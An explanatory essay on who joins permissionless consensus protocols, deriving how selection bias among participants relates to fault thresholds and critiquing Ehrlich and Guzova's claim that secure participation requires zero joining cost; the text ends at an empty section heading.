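# Rational but lazy participation: who joins a consensus protocol when the reward must exceed the cost

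## What does a node decide when it joins a consensus protocol?

A consensus protocol is a set of rules by which many computers keep one shared record, even though messages may arrive late and some computers may misbehave. Computer scientists have studied such protocols for more than forty years, at first for jobs like copying a database across several machines so that the service survives when one breaks down. A single company or agency usually owned all the machines. Blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same idea to record payments and contracts, but strangers own the computers, and anyone may add one or switch one off. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) call this the permissionless setting in *Permissionless Consensus*.

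A node is a computer, together with its operator, that could take part in a protocol. A node that has joined is a participant. Nobody appoints the participants of a permissionless protocol, so each node must decide whether taking part is worth the expense. In *KRNC*, Ehrlich and Guzova (2020) describe "rational but lazy" nodes, which join if they think the reward exceeds the cost and otherwise stay out.

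### Agreement and the fault threshold

Some participants will break the protocol's rules because of a crash, a bug or malice. Analysts call these nodes faulty and usually assume the worst case, in which one adversary controls them all. An honest node follows the rules once it joins, but it may decline to join.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows why agreement fails when too many participants are faulty. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the second reports having received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is the traitor, the first must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. But the first would hear the same two messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent each lieutenant a different order, so he must attack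 in that case too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant, who in that case did receive "retreat", must retreat. One traitor among three is therefore enough to make the two loyal officers do opposite things. The paper extends the result to larger armies by letting each of the three stand for a third of the generals.

Voting protocols have the same limit. Suppose there are 100 participants with one vote each, and a block of transactions becomes final when 67 of them have signed it. Two conflicting blocks would need 134 signatures in total, so at least 34 participants would have to sign both, which the rules forbid. Both blocks can therefore become final only if at least 34 participants are faulty. Those 34 could also prevent any block from becoming final by refusing to sign, because the other 66 would be one signature short.

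The fault threshold, θ, is the faulty share at which the guarantees fail. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden put it at one third where messages may suffer long and unpredictable delays, and at one half, for most versions of the problem, where every message arrives within a known time. No permissionless protocol can have a threshold above one half, because faulty participants with as much voting weight as the honest ones can produce a rival history with equal support, and a newcomer has no basis for choosing between the two. If y is the faulty share among participants, the protocol is safe while y is below θ. Only nodes that joined count towards y, so honest nodes that stay out do not help meet this condition.

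### Open membership and the Sybil attack

Counting votes works only if voters can be told apart, but on an open network a single operator can create a thousand accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named this attack and proved that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under conditions that no large network meets. The best partial defence he found was to make each identity complete a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computing puzzle. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can pass as ten machines. The puzzles must also go out to everyone at the same time, or one machine can solve them in turn under different names.

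*Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, proposes counting computing power instead of identities. To add a block, a participant must find a number that, when combined with the block's contents and put through a scrambling function, gives an output starting with a required number of zeros. The only way to find the number is trial and error, but anyone can check it in one step. Participants accept the longest chain of such blocks. Under this scheme, called proof of work, splitting one's computers among a thousand names gains nothing, because the same machines still make the same number of guesses.

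Nakamoto's calculations also show that the danger grows well before an attacker controls half of the computing power. A recipient who accepts a 0.1% risk that someone rewrites a payment needs to wait for five further blocks if the attacker has 10%. The wait rises to 24 blocks against 30% and 340 blocks against 45%, which is more than two days at one block every ten minutes, and no wait is long enough against 50%.

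In proof of stake, voting power comes from money rather than computing power. Participants who vote on blocks, called validators, lock up some of the network's cryptocurrency, and each validator's vote is weighted by this stake. Efron, Neu and Pitassi, in *Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus*, describe proof of stake as the dominant approach today. Because the protocol controls the locked stake, the network can destroy part of it as a penalty, called slashing. Ethereum's guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences: proposing two blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that would change settled history. The offender immediately loses a small part of its stake and leaves the network over 36 days. Halfway through that period, it receives a second penalty, which grows with the amount of other stake slashed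 around the same time. The total penalty is therefore small for a lone mistake but can reach the entire stake in a large coordinated attack.

Either mechanism stops one operator from passing as a crowd. Neither makes anyone turn up, and both attach a price to turning up.

### What a node pays and what it receives

Under proof of work, a node pays mostly for hardware and electricity, and the cost rises with its voting weight. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) puts the cost of controlling 51% of Bitcoin's computing power for one hour at $1.7 million. A proof-of-stake validator needs a reliable machine, storage and bandwidth to follow the network and sign messages, and these cost about the same whatever the size of its stake. The same paper gives the example of a professional-grade node on the Cardano network, which costs $180 a month.

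Locking up capital also costs the holder what the money could have earned elsewhere. A holder who commits $10,000 that would otherwise have earned 4% a year gives up $400 a year. Somebody also has to look after the machine. Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis (2023), in *Blockchain Participation Games*, include the operator's effort, along with money, in the cost of taking part, and keeping the software running and up to date can easily be what puts an amateur off. Together these make up the joining cost, c.

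The node weighs the cost of joining, c, against the reward, r. In Bitcoin the reward consists of newly created coins and the fees that users attach to their transactions. Most networks pay by lottery. In each period the protocol picks some of the participants for a task, such as proposing a block, and pays those who carry it out. The node therefore considers the average payment. A payment of 200 with a selection probability, q, of one in twenty is worth 10 per period, and the node incurs its joining cost whether or not it is selected. Chaidos and colleagues add that there may be no payment at all if too few of the selected nodes contribute, in which case the participants lose c.

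A working protocol can also have a public value, v, such as reliable payments on a blockchain, which users receive equally whether or not they run a node. This value gives them a reason to join only to the extent that one more participant makes the protocol more likely to work, which in a network of thousands is very little.

### The joining rule

Ehrlich and Guzova put the decision in one line. Node n joins if and only if

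r_n > c_n

where r_n is the reward and c_n the cost as node n perceives them. The nodes that stay out are those for which r_n ≤ c_n. (In the paper the inequality for this second group is printed the wrong way round, which would contradict the rule stated just before it.) A node that expects exactly to break even stays out. This is the lazy part: doing nothing is the default, and it takes a gain to shift the node from it.

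Suppose five nodes each expect a reward of 10, and their costs are 2, 6, 9, 12 and 15.

| Node | Cost | Gain from joining at reward 10 | Gain from joining at reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 9 | 1 | −4 |
| D | 12 | −2 | −7 |
| E | 15 | −5 | −10 |

A, B and C join. If the reward falls by half, only A remains, so participation drops by two thirds. With a different spread of costs, the same cut might have removed none of the nodes or all of them, so the number of nodes in a network depends on their costs as well as the size of the reward.

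A node's decision depends on what its operator believes the reward will be worth, as well as on the cost. C expects a reward of 10 against a cost of 9. If its operator comes to believe that the coin in which the reward is paid will lose a fifth of its value, the expected reward falls to 8 and C leaves, though nothing about the machine or the protocol has changed. Another operator with the same machine and a more optimistic view of the coin would stay. Ehrlich and Guzova assume that nodes know the cost but can only guess at the reward, and that their guesses may differ. This is a reasonable assumption when the reward is paid in a new cryptocurrency.

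Bitcoin mining in 2026 fits the rule quite well. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that a meaningful share of the world's mining machines were shutting down as revenue worsened, and that total computing power was about 12% below its late-2025 peak. Some owners were turning their power supply over to AI data centers. The income a site could earn from such a use is part of the cost of continuing to mine. In December, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reported that certain machine models were running at a loss. These are trade-press accounts of a market in which several things changed at once, so they illustrate the rule more than they test it.

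Ehrlich and Guzova argue from the joining rule that a permissionless protocol is verifiably secure only if joining costs nothing. That conclusion needs checking because they had a commercial interest in it. They were chief computer scientist and lead mathematician at Krnc Inc., which promoted its own protocol, KRNC. They advertised KRNC as offering free participation, and patent applications covered its central mechanism. The rule itself does not depend on their conclusion and is older than their paper. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) had already written in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* that self-interested nodes will refuse to take part unless the long-term benefit offsets the cost.

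### Staying out, skipping the work, attacking

A selfish node can decline to join, join without doing the work, or attack the protocol, and each choice has different consequences. A node that declines breaks no rule and leaves the protocol to others. A node that joins and collects rewards but skips the checking it is paid for saves a further cost, the work cost w, and may go unnoticed for a long time. An attacker has a different goal, such as spending the same coins twice.

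On Ethereum, someone who never stakes loses nothing. A validator that misses certain votes loses about as much as it would have earned by casting them, and one that signs contradictory votes can be slashed.

The harm from a node's absence also depends on when the absence begins. In the example of 100 votes, a node that never registered is not among the 100, and the other participants can reach 67 without it. A registered validator that stops voting still counts in the total, so 34 idle validators can stop the protocol just as 34 hostile ones can. A node that never joins can still affect the make-up of the group, since a less honest node may take its place.

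### Other accounts of who takes part

Older theory did not need a joining rule. In the permissioned setting, as Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define it, the list of participants is fixed when the protocol starts, and everyone on the list takes part. Whoever draws up the list decides who joins and can try to arrange an honest majority.

The "sleepy" model, which Efron and colleagues credit to Pass and Shi, keeps a fixed list of registered nodes but allows them to go offline. The adversary chooses which nodes are awake at each moment. The model deliberately requires no reason for sleeping, so that a proof must cover every pattern of absence, including those that laziness would produce, without anyone having to estimate costs or rewards. However, the model needs a strong assumption about who is awake. The awake honest nodes must at least outnumber the awake faulty ones, and most proofs make the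 stronger assumption that the honest nodes awake at any time outnumber the faulty nodes awake at any other time. They need this because a faulty node that wakes once can give its secret keys to its allies, who can keep voting in its name after it has left.

The joining rule can affect whether the sleepy model's assumption of an honest awake majority holds. If a cut in rewards drives away honest nodes faster than faulty ones, that majority may be lost. The model can describe the consequences but can't predict whether this will happen. Absent nodes can also prevent agreement when every node is honest. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if registered nodes may drop out unannounced and messages may be long delayed, no protocol can reliably reach agreement, because the nodes still running cannot tell whether the others have left or are only slow to answer.

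Aiyer and colleagues sorted nodes by motive. Byzantine nodes may do anything, altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when doing so does not benefit them, and rational nodes depart from it whenever that raises their net benefit. The researchers built a backup service on this scheme for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, with a trusted authority deciding who could enter. The scheme mainly describes how nodes behave after they join. Ehrlich and Guzova's honest node acts like a rational node when deciding whether to join and like an altruistic one afterwards. Real operators probably do not switch motives so neatly, but the simplification isolates the effect of the joining decision. *CoBRA* (2025), on proof-of-stake voting, makes the opposite simplification. It assumes that rewards already exceed the costs of taking part and studies only whether validators misbehave.

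So far the reward has been fixed, so each of the five nodes could decide without considering the others. Usually, though, what one node earns depends on how many others join. Theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each node, such that no node would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Chaidos and colleagues point out that if a protocol needs at least two contributors to make progress, everyone staying out is an equilibrium, because a node that joined alone would bear the cost and earn nothing.

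## How can the nodes that join be less honest than the population they come from?

Trust in a permissionless protocol usually starts from a belief about people in general. Silvio Micali, the cryptographer behind the Algorand blockchain, said in a 2017 interview quoted by Ehrlich and Guzova that "society would not exist at all if there were not an honest majority". He also warned against assuming the same of a "specialized group of people". Protocol participants are such a group because they are the nodes whose operators found joining worthwhile. If 10% of the nodes that could join are faulty, the faulty share of those that do join could be 10%, 3% or 57%. The difference between the two shares is the selection bias.

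### Deriving the selection bias

Each node n joins with probability ρ_n, its participation propensity. Outsiders can only assign a probability because they do not know what each operator expects to earn or spend. The label Y_n is 1 if node n is faulty and 0 if it is honest. The average of the labels over all N nodes, Y, is the faulty share of the population.

The expected number of participants is the sum of all the propensities, or N times their mean. To get the expected number of faulty participants, multiply each node's propensity by its label before adding, so that the honest nodes drop out of the sum. The faulty share among participants is the second number divided by the first:

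y ≈ (sum of ρ_n × Y_n) / (N × mean ρ)

The two sides are only approximately equal, because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of two averages. With hundreds of participants the difference is negligible. Subtracting Y from both sides gives the bias:

y − Y ≈ (mean of ρ_n × Y_n − mean ρ × Y) / mean ρ = Cov(ρ, Y) / mean ρ

Cov(ρ, Y) is the covariance between a node's propensity to join and its faultiness. It is positive if faulty nodes join more readily than honest ones, zero if both join at the same rate, and negative if honest nodes join more readily.

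Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodes are faulty, and 60% of the faulty nodes and 5% of the honest ones join. The protocol then has 60 faulty participants and 45 honest ones, so the faulty share is 60 out of 105, or 57%. The formula gives the same answer. The mean propensity is 0.105. With only two joining rates, the covariance is Y × (1 − Y) times the difference between them, which is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.0495. Dividing by 0.105 gives a bias of 0.47, and adding the original 0.10 gives 0.57.

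Low participation does not cause bias by itself. If every node in the population had the same 1% chance of joining, about ten would join, and on average one of them would be faulty. At least a third of ten such participants could be faulty by chance, with a probability of 1.3%, but with 100 participants the probability is below one in a billion. A larger population does not reduce the bias caused by unequal joining rates. If 60% of faulty nodes and 5% of honest nodes join, on average about 57% of participants are faulty, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Rates of 6% and 0.5% produce the same share.

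Ehrlich and Guzova state that the bias can never be negative, arguing that costs deter honest nodes at least as much as faulty ones. The formula does not require this. If 5% of the faulty nodes and 20% of the honest ones joined, the faulty share among participants would be under 3%.

### How much more readily can faulty nodes join?

Write ρ_F for the joining rate of faulty nodes and ρ_H for that of honest nodes. The faulty share among participants is then

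y = Y × ρ_F / (Y × ρ_F + (1 − Y) × ρ_H)

The protocol is safe while y is below the fault threshold, θ. Putting this expression into y < θ and rearranging gives a limit on the ratio of the two rates:

ρ_F / ρ_H < [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − Y) / Y]

| Faulty share of the population | Limit on the ratio if θ = 1/2 | Limit on the ratio if θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
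| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In the example the ratio was 12, which is over both limits for a population that is 10% faulty. The limits are much higher when fewer nodes are faulty. If 1% of the population is faulty, faulty nodes would have to be almost a hundred times as likely to join as honest ones to reach half of the votes. If 30% is faulty, a protocol with a threshold of one third fails when faulty nodes are only a fifth more likely to join.

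Selection bias can do harm well below the threshold, because the safe waiting time for a Bitcoin payment rises steeply with the attackers' share of the computing power. Suppose that 10% of potential miners are faulty and that all have equally powerful machines. The faulty miners reach 30% of the computing power if they are 3.9 times as likely to join as the honest ones, and 45% if they are 7.4 times as likely.

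Ehrlich and Guzova argue that raising participation is the remedy. They calculate that increasing the mean propensity from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the bias, and increasing it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the bias by 17%. Both figures assume that the covariance stays the same, so faulty and honest nodes gain the same number of percentage points. Higher participation lowers the faulty share only if the newcomers are more honest than the nodes already there. If participation in the example rose from 60% to 70% among faulty nodes and from 5% to 15% among honest ones, the faulty share would fall from 57% to 34%. But if both rates rose by half, to 90% and 7.5%, the faulty share would still be 57%, even with 50% more participants.

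### If every faulty node joins

Nobody can measure the two joining rates directly, because faulty nodes do not identify themselves. Ehrlich and Guzova therefore consider the worst case, in which the adversary brings every faulty node in the population into the protocol. If the participants make up a fraction P of the population, the faulty share among them is Y / P, which is below θ only if P is greater than Y / θ. They apply this rule to 4 billion internet users with a threshold of one half. The last column of the table extends their figures to a threshold of one third.

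| Faulty share of the population | Participation needed if θ = 1/2 | Participants needed if θ = 1/2 | Participants needed if θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 2% | 80 million | 120 million |
| 10% | over 20% | 800 million | 1.2 billion |
| 20% | over 40% | 1.6 billion | 2.4 billion |

No blockchain has nearly this many nodes. The arithmetic is right, but these numbers are needed only for certainty. A protocol with fewer participants can still be safe if faulty nodes join at roughly the same rate as everyone else, but it has no proof of safety that relies only on the honesty of the population.

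If 10% of internet users are faulty, the worst case also requires 400 million people or their machines to join on one adversary's instructions. The result depends heavily on the starting population. Most internet users will never consider running a node. Far fewer people might, so a much smaller network would satisfy the rule for them. However, nobody has grounds for a confident estimate of the faulty share of that narrower group, whereas Micali's remark at least gives a reason to believe that most people in general are honest.

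### The book-prize attack

In what Ehrlich and Guzova call a book-prize attack, an adversary makes the participants more faulty than the population by bringing in faulty nodes or keeping honest ones out. The name comes from the 2005 Dutch Book of the Year award, which the public decided in an online vote. Bethlehem's *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (2009) reports that more than 90,000 people voted and 72% chose a new Dutch translation of the Bible that was not among the nominated books. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it. AgenSIR's news report *Holland* (2005) put the previous year's turnout at about 40,000. The Week's *The Bible has gone user-friendly*, drawing on a Dutch editorial, says the translation was not strictly eligible because it was not a Dutch book, but the committee made an exception.

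Ehrlich and Guzova report that the organizers checked voters against an outside identity register to enforce one vote per person, so fake accounts did not decide the result. About 65,000 people decided it, roughly half a percent of the 12.8 million Dutch adults. Most of the others had no strong view and did not vote.

"Attack" is a rather harsh word for this campaign. Bethlehem calls it completely within the rules, though he adds that its voters clearly did not represent the Dutch population. The translation was popular, with about 650,000 copies sold by then, according to AgenSIR. The campaigners also wanted to win a prize, whereas a faulty node may want to break the system that counts the votes. The case is good evidence that a motivated minority can dominate an open vote even when every voter is a real person, but it doesn't show how many such people would want to attack a blockchain.

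Ehrlich and Guzova also show the effect in a diagram adapted from an early paper on proof of work. Four nodes have access to a network, and one of them is faulty. With a threshold of one third, the honest nodes are safe as long as all four take part. In the adapted version, two honest nodes stay out, so the adversary's share rises from 25% to 50%. The adversary then invents two more identities, which gives it three of the four in the network. Weighting votes by computing power should counter this, and in the original diagram it cut the adversary's share to two ninths of the votes. With two honest nodes missing, the adversary still has two thirds of the weighted votes. The example is somewhat skewed, though, because the two absent nodes owned 12 of the 14 units of honest computing power. Losing the weakest honest nodes would have mattered far less.

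The same problem arises in the study of ordinary elections. *Safe Voting* (2020) analyzes votes in which some accounts are fake and some honest voters abstain. It finds a better trade-off between safety and the ability to reach decisions when the honest voters who take part are a random sample of all honest voters than when they can be any subset.

### A formula from survey statistics

Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the bias formula to a 1988 paper by Jelke Bethlehem, a statistician at Statistics Netherlands. He wanted to know how far a survey goes wrong when some people do not answer it. Answering the survey corresponds to joining a protocol, and whatever the survey measures, such as income, corresponds to the faulty label.

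Bethlehem also derived a worst case. A covariance is the product of three things: the correlation between the two quantities, which cannot exceed 1, and the standard deviation of each, which measures how widely its values spread around their mean. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation S(Y) is √(Y × (1 − Y)), or 0.3 when 10% of nodes are faulty. The standard deviation of the propensities is largest when every node is either certain to join or certain to stay out. Putting the largest possible values into the formula gives

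y − Y ≤ S(Y) × √(1/mean ρ − 1)

Bethlehem used this to compare surveys. A survey with a 70% response rate can be wrong by at most 0.65 standard deviations. A Dutch web survey open to anyone drew 170,000 answers, from 1.3% of adults, and could be wrong by as much as 8.61 standard deviations.

Ehrlich and Guzova apply the same bound to protocols, where it is far too loose. With 10% of the population faulty and a mean propensity of 0.2, it allows a bias of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so up to 70% of participants could be faulty. But faulty nodes make up only 10% of the population and participants make up 20%, so at most 50% of participants can be faulty.

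The bound is too high at every participation level except 10%, because its worst cases cannot occur together at any other level. A correlation of 1 means that all faulty nodes share one propensity to join and all honest nodes share another. The largest spread requires those propensities to be 1 for faulty nodes and 0 for honest ones, so exactly the faulty nodes join and participation is 10%. The true maximum faulty share among the nodes that join is Y / mean ρ, or 100% if participation is at or below the faulty share of the population.

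| Mean propensity | Faulty share the bound allows | Largest possible faulty share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 141% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |

The error makes protocols look more fragile than they are. Under this bound, participation would have to exceed 36% to keep the faulty share below one half, but under Ehrlich and Guzova's own worst-case rule it only has to exceed 20%.

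### The 20% standard

Ehrlich and Guzova then ask how much bias a protocol should tolerate. They borrow a standard from opinion research, where, they say, response rates below 20% are unacceptable. They argue that a protocol that secures money should be at least as reliable as a poll, so at least a fifth of the population, or 800 million internet users, must take part.

They cite a 2017 working paper by the Swedish statistician Dan Hedlin. The summary of the published version, *Is there a 'safe area'* (Hedlin, 2020), describes a region rather than a cutoff. The region is defined jointly by the response rate and the correlation between responding and the thing measured, and within it the bias is small and the response rate has little effect on the bias. Lundmark and Backström (2025) cite Hedlin when they give a correlation of less than about 0.07 as an example of a small one. Hedlin also mentions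 a survey of a random sample from a web panel in which about 95% of people did not respond, though he adds that such figures make most survey methodologists apprehensive.

Statisticians disagree about how well a survey's response rate predicts bias. Flygare and Hedlin cite reviews of many surveys that found it a poor predictor, and a later re-analysis that found it "far from irrelevant". They also ran two small surveys in Sweden for which they already had the true figures. In a postal survey in the town of Solna, 41% of people responded, and the respondents' average income was 383,000 kronor against 352,000 for the whole sample, an error of 9%. In a survey of a university department, only 28% responded, but their average salary was almost identical to that of their colleagues who did not. The second result may be luck, since the department had just 82 members.

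Even a firm 20% rule for polls would suit a protocol poorly. A pollster wants an estimate within a few points of the truth, but a protocol only requires the faulty share of participants to stay below its threshold. If 1% of the population is faulty, then at 20% participation faulty nodes can make up at most 5% of those who join, so the rule is stricter than necessary. If 20% of the population is faulty, they can make up everyone who joins, so the rule guarantees nothing.

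### Surveys checked against the truth

Survey researchers have an advantage over protocol designers because they can sometimes compare the people who took part with an independent count of the population.

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided such a count in the United States. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel of only about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey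 was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

The error formula that Bradley and colleagues use is

error = correlation × √((N − n) / n) × S

where N is the size of the population, n the number of responses and S the standard deviation of the quantity measured. This is Bethlehem's formula applied to the people who actually responded. The middle term grows as n becomes a smaller part of N, so in a huge population a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Leaving aside the survey's own adjustments, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to explain the 17 points.

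The same arithmetic gives alarming results for a small network. Suppose that 1 million nodes join out of 4 billion, and that 10% of the 4 billion are faulty. A correlation of 0.02 between being faulty and joining raises the faulty share of the network to about 50%. If 40% of the population joined, the same correlation would add less than one percentage point. This is the strongest case for Ehrlich and Guzova's worry about low participation. But although 0.02 looks small, in the network of 1 million it means that a faulty node is about nine times as likely to join as an honest one, as the table of safe ratios requires. Whether that is plausible depends on what the nodes want and what joining costs them.

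The vaccine figures suggest how strong selection can be when nobody is organizing it. If the true rate in mid-May was about 60%, an estimate of 77% means that vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely as others to respond. Selection of that strength would raise a faulty share of 10% to about 20%, which is under both thresholds, and a share of 20% to about 36%, which is over one third.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14. For Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of these surveys, 24 were significantly too high and five significantly too low. Selection can therefore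 bias results in either direction, even for the same question in the same country.

The accurate American panel avoided most of the problem by choosing whom to ask. Ipsos invited people by post from a list of addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to those who had none. A permissionless protocol cannot do this because it has no list of the nodes that could join. It also cannot correct the result afterwards by giving more weight to groups that responded too rarely, as pollsters do, because it has no way to identify the faulty participants.

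### When capital decides the votes

So far each participant has had one vote. In a blockchain, voting power depends on computing power or stake, so the fraction of participants who are faulty can overstate or understate the adversary's share of the votes. Suppose the 60 faulty participants in the first example own 10 coins each and the 45 honest ones own 100 each. The faulty participants are 57% of the total, but they hold 600 of the 5,100 coins, or 12% of the votes. If one of them owned 10,000 coins instead of 10, the adversary would have about 70% of the votes.

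Ehrlich and Guzova handle this by treating a node with v units of the resource as v separate voters with one unit each. The same formulas then apply, with Y as the faulty share of all the units in the population and participation as the fraction of those units committed to the protocol.

Ehrlich and Guzova measure the population in money rather than computing power, because anyone who wants more computing power can buy it. Nakamoto expected computing power to come close to one person, one vote, because most people owned about one processor. Once mining became profitable, specialized machines took over, and an ordinary computer now has practically no weight. Relying on a measurement of how much computing power honest people owned before Bitcoin began would therefore have been a mistake. Ehrlich and Guzova assume that the adversary can exchange what it owns for any other resource but cannot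 make itself richer. An adversary with a share θ of all wealth can then obtain a share θ of any resource, and no way of weighting votes will keep it out.

From this they calculate a minimum size for a secure network. They put the world's government-issued money at about $80 trillion and apply the 20% standard from surveys, which gives $16 trillion. The largest sale of new coins by a proof-of-stake network had reportedly raised $4 billion, one four-thousandth of that. They add that the $4 billion may be overstated, because organizers can secretly agree to return money to some large buyers.

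The $16 trillion is hard to defend as a minimum. It has all the weaknesses of the 20% standard, and it matches the worst-case rule with a threshold of one half only if the attacker is willing to spend $8 trillion, a tenth of all the money, to take over a single network. A more useful calculation starts from the stake that honest participants have committed. If that is $4 billion, an attacker needs another $4 billion to hold half of the votes, or $2 billion to hold a third. At those prices, the network is safe from anyone who can't or won't spend that much. But a buyer trying to acquire a third of a coin's supply would push the price up, and many holders might refuse to sell. Ehrlich and Guzova's proof leaves this out. Their choice of population also suits their own product, since KRNC was to hand out votes in proportion to bank balances.

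Their point about timing does not depend on the $16 trillion. In proof of work, new miners can dilute an early attacker's share by bringing more machines. In proof of stake, newcomers usually have to buy coins from existing holders, so a bias among the first buyers can last. If an adversary buys 400 of the first 1,000 coins and everyone earns 5% a year in new coins, it has 420 out of 1,050 a year later, which is still 40%. It can also move its coins among many accounts of its own, so that ownership appears to spread while it keeps the same votes. Ehrlich and Guzova call this a pseudo-transfer attack. An observer cannot tell from the record of transfers how many owners the accounts have.

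## Does a cost of joining keep honest nodes out first?

Ehrlich and Guzova base their claim that the selection bias can never be negative on a game in which honest and faulty nodes face the same joining cost. From the same game they also conclude, more broadly, that a permissionless protocol can be verifiably secure only if joining costs nothing. Bitcoin and Ethereum don't meet this condition because, to stop one operator from posing as many participants, they make voting power expensive.

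### The game

Ehrlich and Guzova begin by giving every node exactly one vote, which rules out Sybil attacks. Each node then decides whether to join. If the faulty share among participants is below the fault threshold, the adversary cannot attack. If the share reaches the threshold, the adversary either attacks or prefers to follow the rules. In all three cases, a node that stays out gets zero, and a participant gets its reward minus its cost.

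| What happens | Honest participant | Faulty participant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack impossible | r − c | r − c |
| Attack possible but declined | r − c | r − c |
| Attack carried out | r_v − c | r_a − c_a |

Here r_v is the reward that remains after an attack has damaged the network's coin. Ehrlich and Guzova assume r_v is smaller than r but above zero. A faulty participant in an attack receives r_a, which is r_v plus its share of the profits. Its cost is c_a, which is c plus any punishment, such as a criminal penalty or the loss of its stake.

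Suppose r is 10, c is 4, r_v is 1, and each faulty node's share of the profits would be 20. Without an attack, every participant gains 6. With an attack, an honest participant loses 3 and an unpunished faulty participant gains 17.

Each node has to decide before it knows which case will arise. It knows its own type and the joining cost. Everyone knows that the reward is positive, but each node has to guess its size, how far an attack would lower the coin's value, and how severe the punishment would be. Only the adversary knows what it would gain from an attack. That gain may exceed anything it could steal, since a competitor or a terrorist might value destroying the ledger for its own sake.

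Ehrlich and Guzova also assume that faulty nodes on average value the reward at least as highly as honest ones do. They say this excludes "trivial" outcomes in which only honest nodes join.

### The zero-cost theorem

Game theorists call an equilibrium pooling if both types of player make the same choice, and separating if they make different ones. When honest and faulty nodes pool, you can't tell a node's type from the fact that it joined. Ehrlich and Guzova call a separating equilibrium adversarially biased if the faulty nodes join and the honest ones stay out.

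Their theorem states that consensus is a "verifiable" equilibrium if and only if joining is free. The equilibrium is Bayesian, meaning that each node does as well as it can given its beliefs about what it cannot observe. "Verifiable" means that outsiders can be certain of the result in advance without knowing those beliefs. If both types are certain to join, the participants are the whole population, and the theorem assumes that the faulty share of the population is below the threshold. The proof therefore uses two lemmas to show when both types are certain to join.

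By one lemma, every separating equilibrium is adversarially biased. Honest and faulty nodes earn the same unless an attack takes place, so only an attack can make them choose differently. If the attack is profitable for faulty nodes but leaves honest ones with a loss, only faulty nodes want to join. For only honest nodes to want to join, punishment would have to make the attack a loss for faulty nodes while honest nodes still profited. But the adversary would then choose not to attack, so both types would earn r − c and both would join.

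The other lemma states that only a cost of zero guarantees that both types join. If c is zero, an honest node gains by joining in all three cases, because even the reward left after an attack is positive. Faulty nodes then join too, since any difference between the types favors them. If c is positive, the uncertain reward may turn out to be worth less than c. Ehrlich and Guzova write that honest nodes will stay out when r_v is below c, even if r is greater than c.

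### The gap in the proof

That last step does not follow. If r_v is below c, an honest participant loses money when an attack happens, but its decision depends on the average over all three cases. If p is the probability of an attack, the node expects a reward of (1 − p) × r + p × r_v. It joins when this exceeds c, which gives

p < (r − c) / (r − r_v)

With r = 10, r_v = 1 and c = 4, the limit is 6/9. The node joins if it thinks an attack is less than two thirds likely, even though an attack would leave it with a loss.

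| Joining cost | Attack probability at which an honest node stays out (r = 10, r_v = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 9 | 11% |

The table shows that a node whose reward comfortably exceeds its cost can tolerate a large risk of attack, and only a node close to breaking even will leave at the first suspicion of one. Ehrlich and Guzova's claim that this risk makes it "impossible to recruit correct agents" once joining has a cost is therefore too strong.

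An honest node will join regardless of its beliefs about attacks only if the cost c is below r_v. Since r_v is known only to be positive, zero is the only cost certain to be below it. The theorem is therefore right that an outsider can guarantee honest participation only when the cost is zero, but it does not predict that honest nodes will stay away when the cost is positive.

In practice, the condition is harder to meet the more an attack reduces a coin's value. Nakamoto suggested that an attacker would undermine the value of its own coins, but the evidence that payment reversals crash a coin's price has been weak, as Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024). If an attack cut the reward only from 10 to 8, a node with a cost of 4 would join no matter how likely it thought an attack was. But attacks are also more attractive when the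 price holds up, because the attacker's coins keep their value too.

Ehrlich and Guzova argue that years without a major attack do not justify a low estimate of p, because a patient adversary would wait until there was more to steal. Their point matters to anyone who intends to keep savings on a ledger for decades. It matters less to a node deciding whether to take part this month, since an adversary that is still waiting will not attack this month. A miner who buys machines that take years to pay for themselves has to look further ahead.

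### What the option to attack is worth

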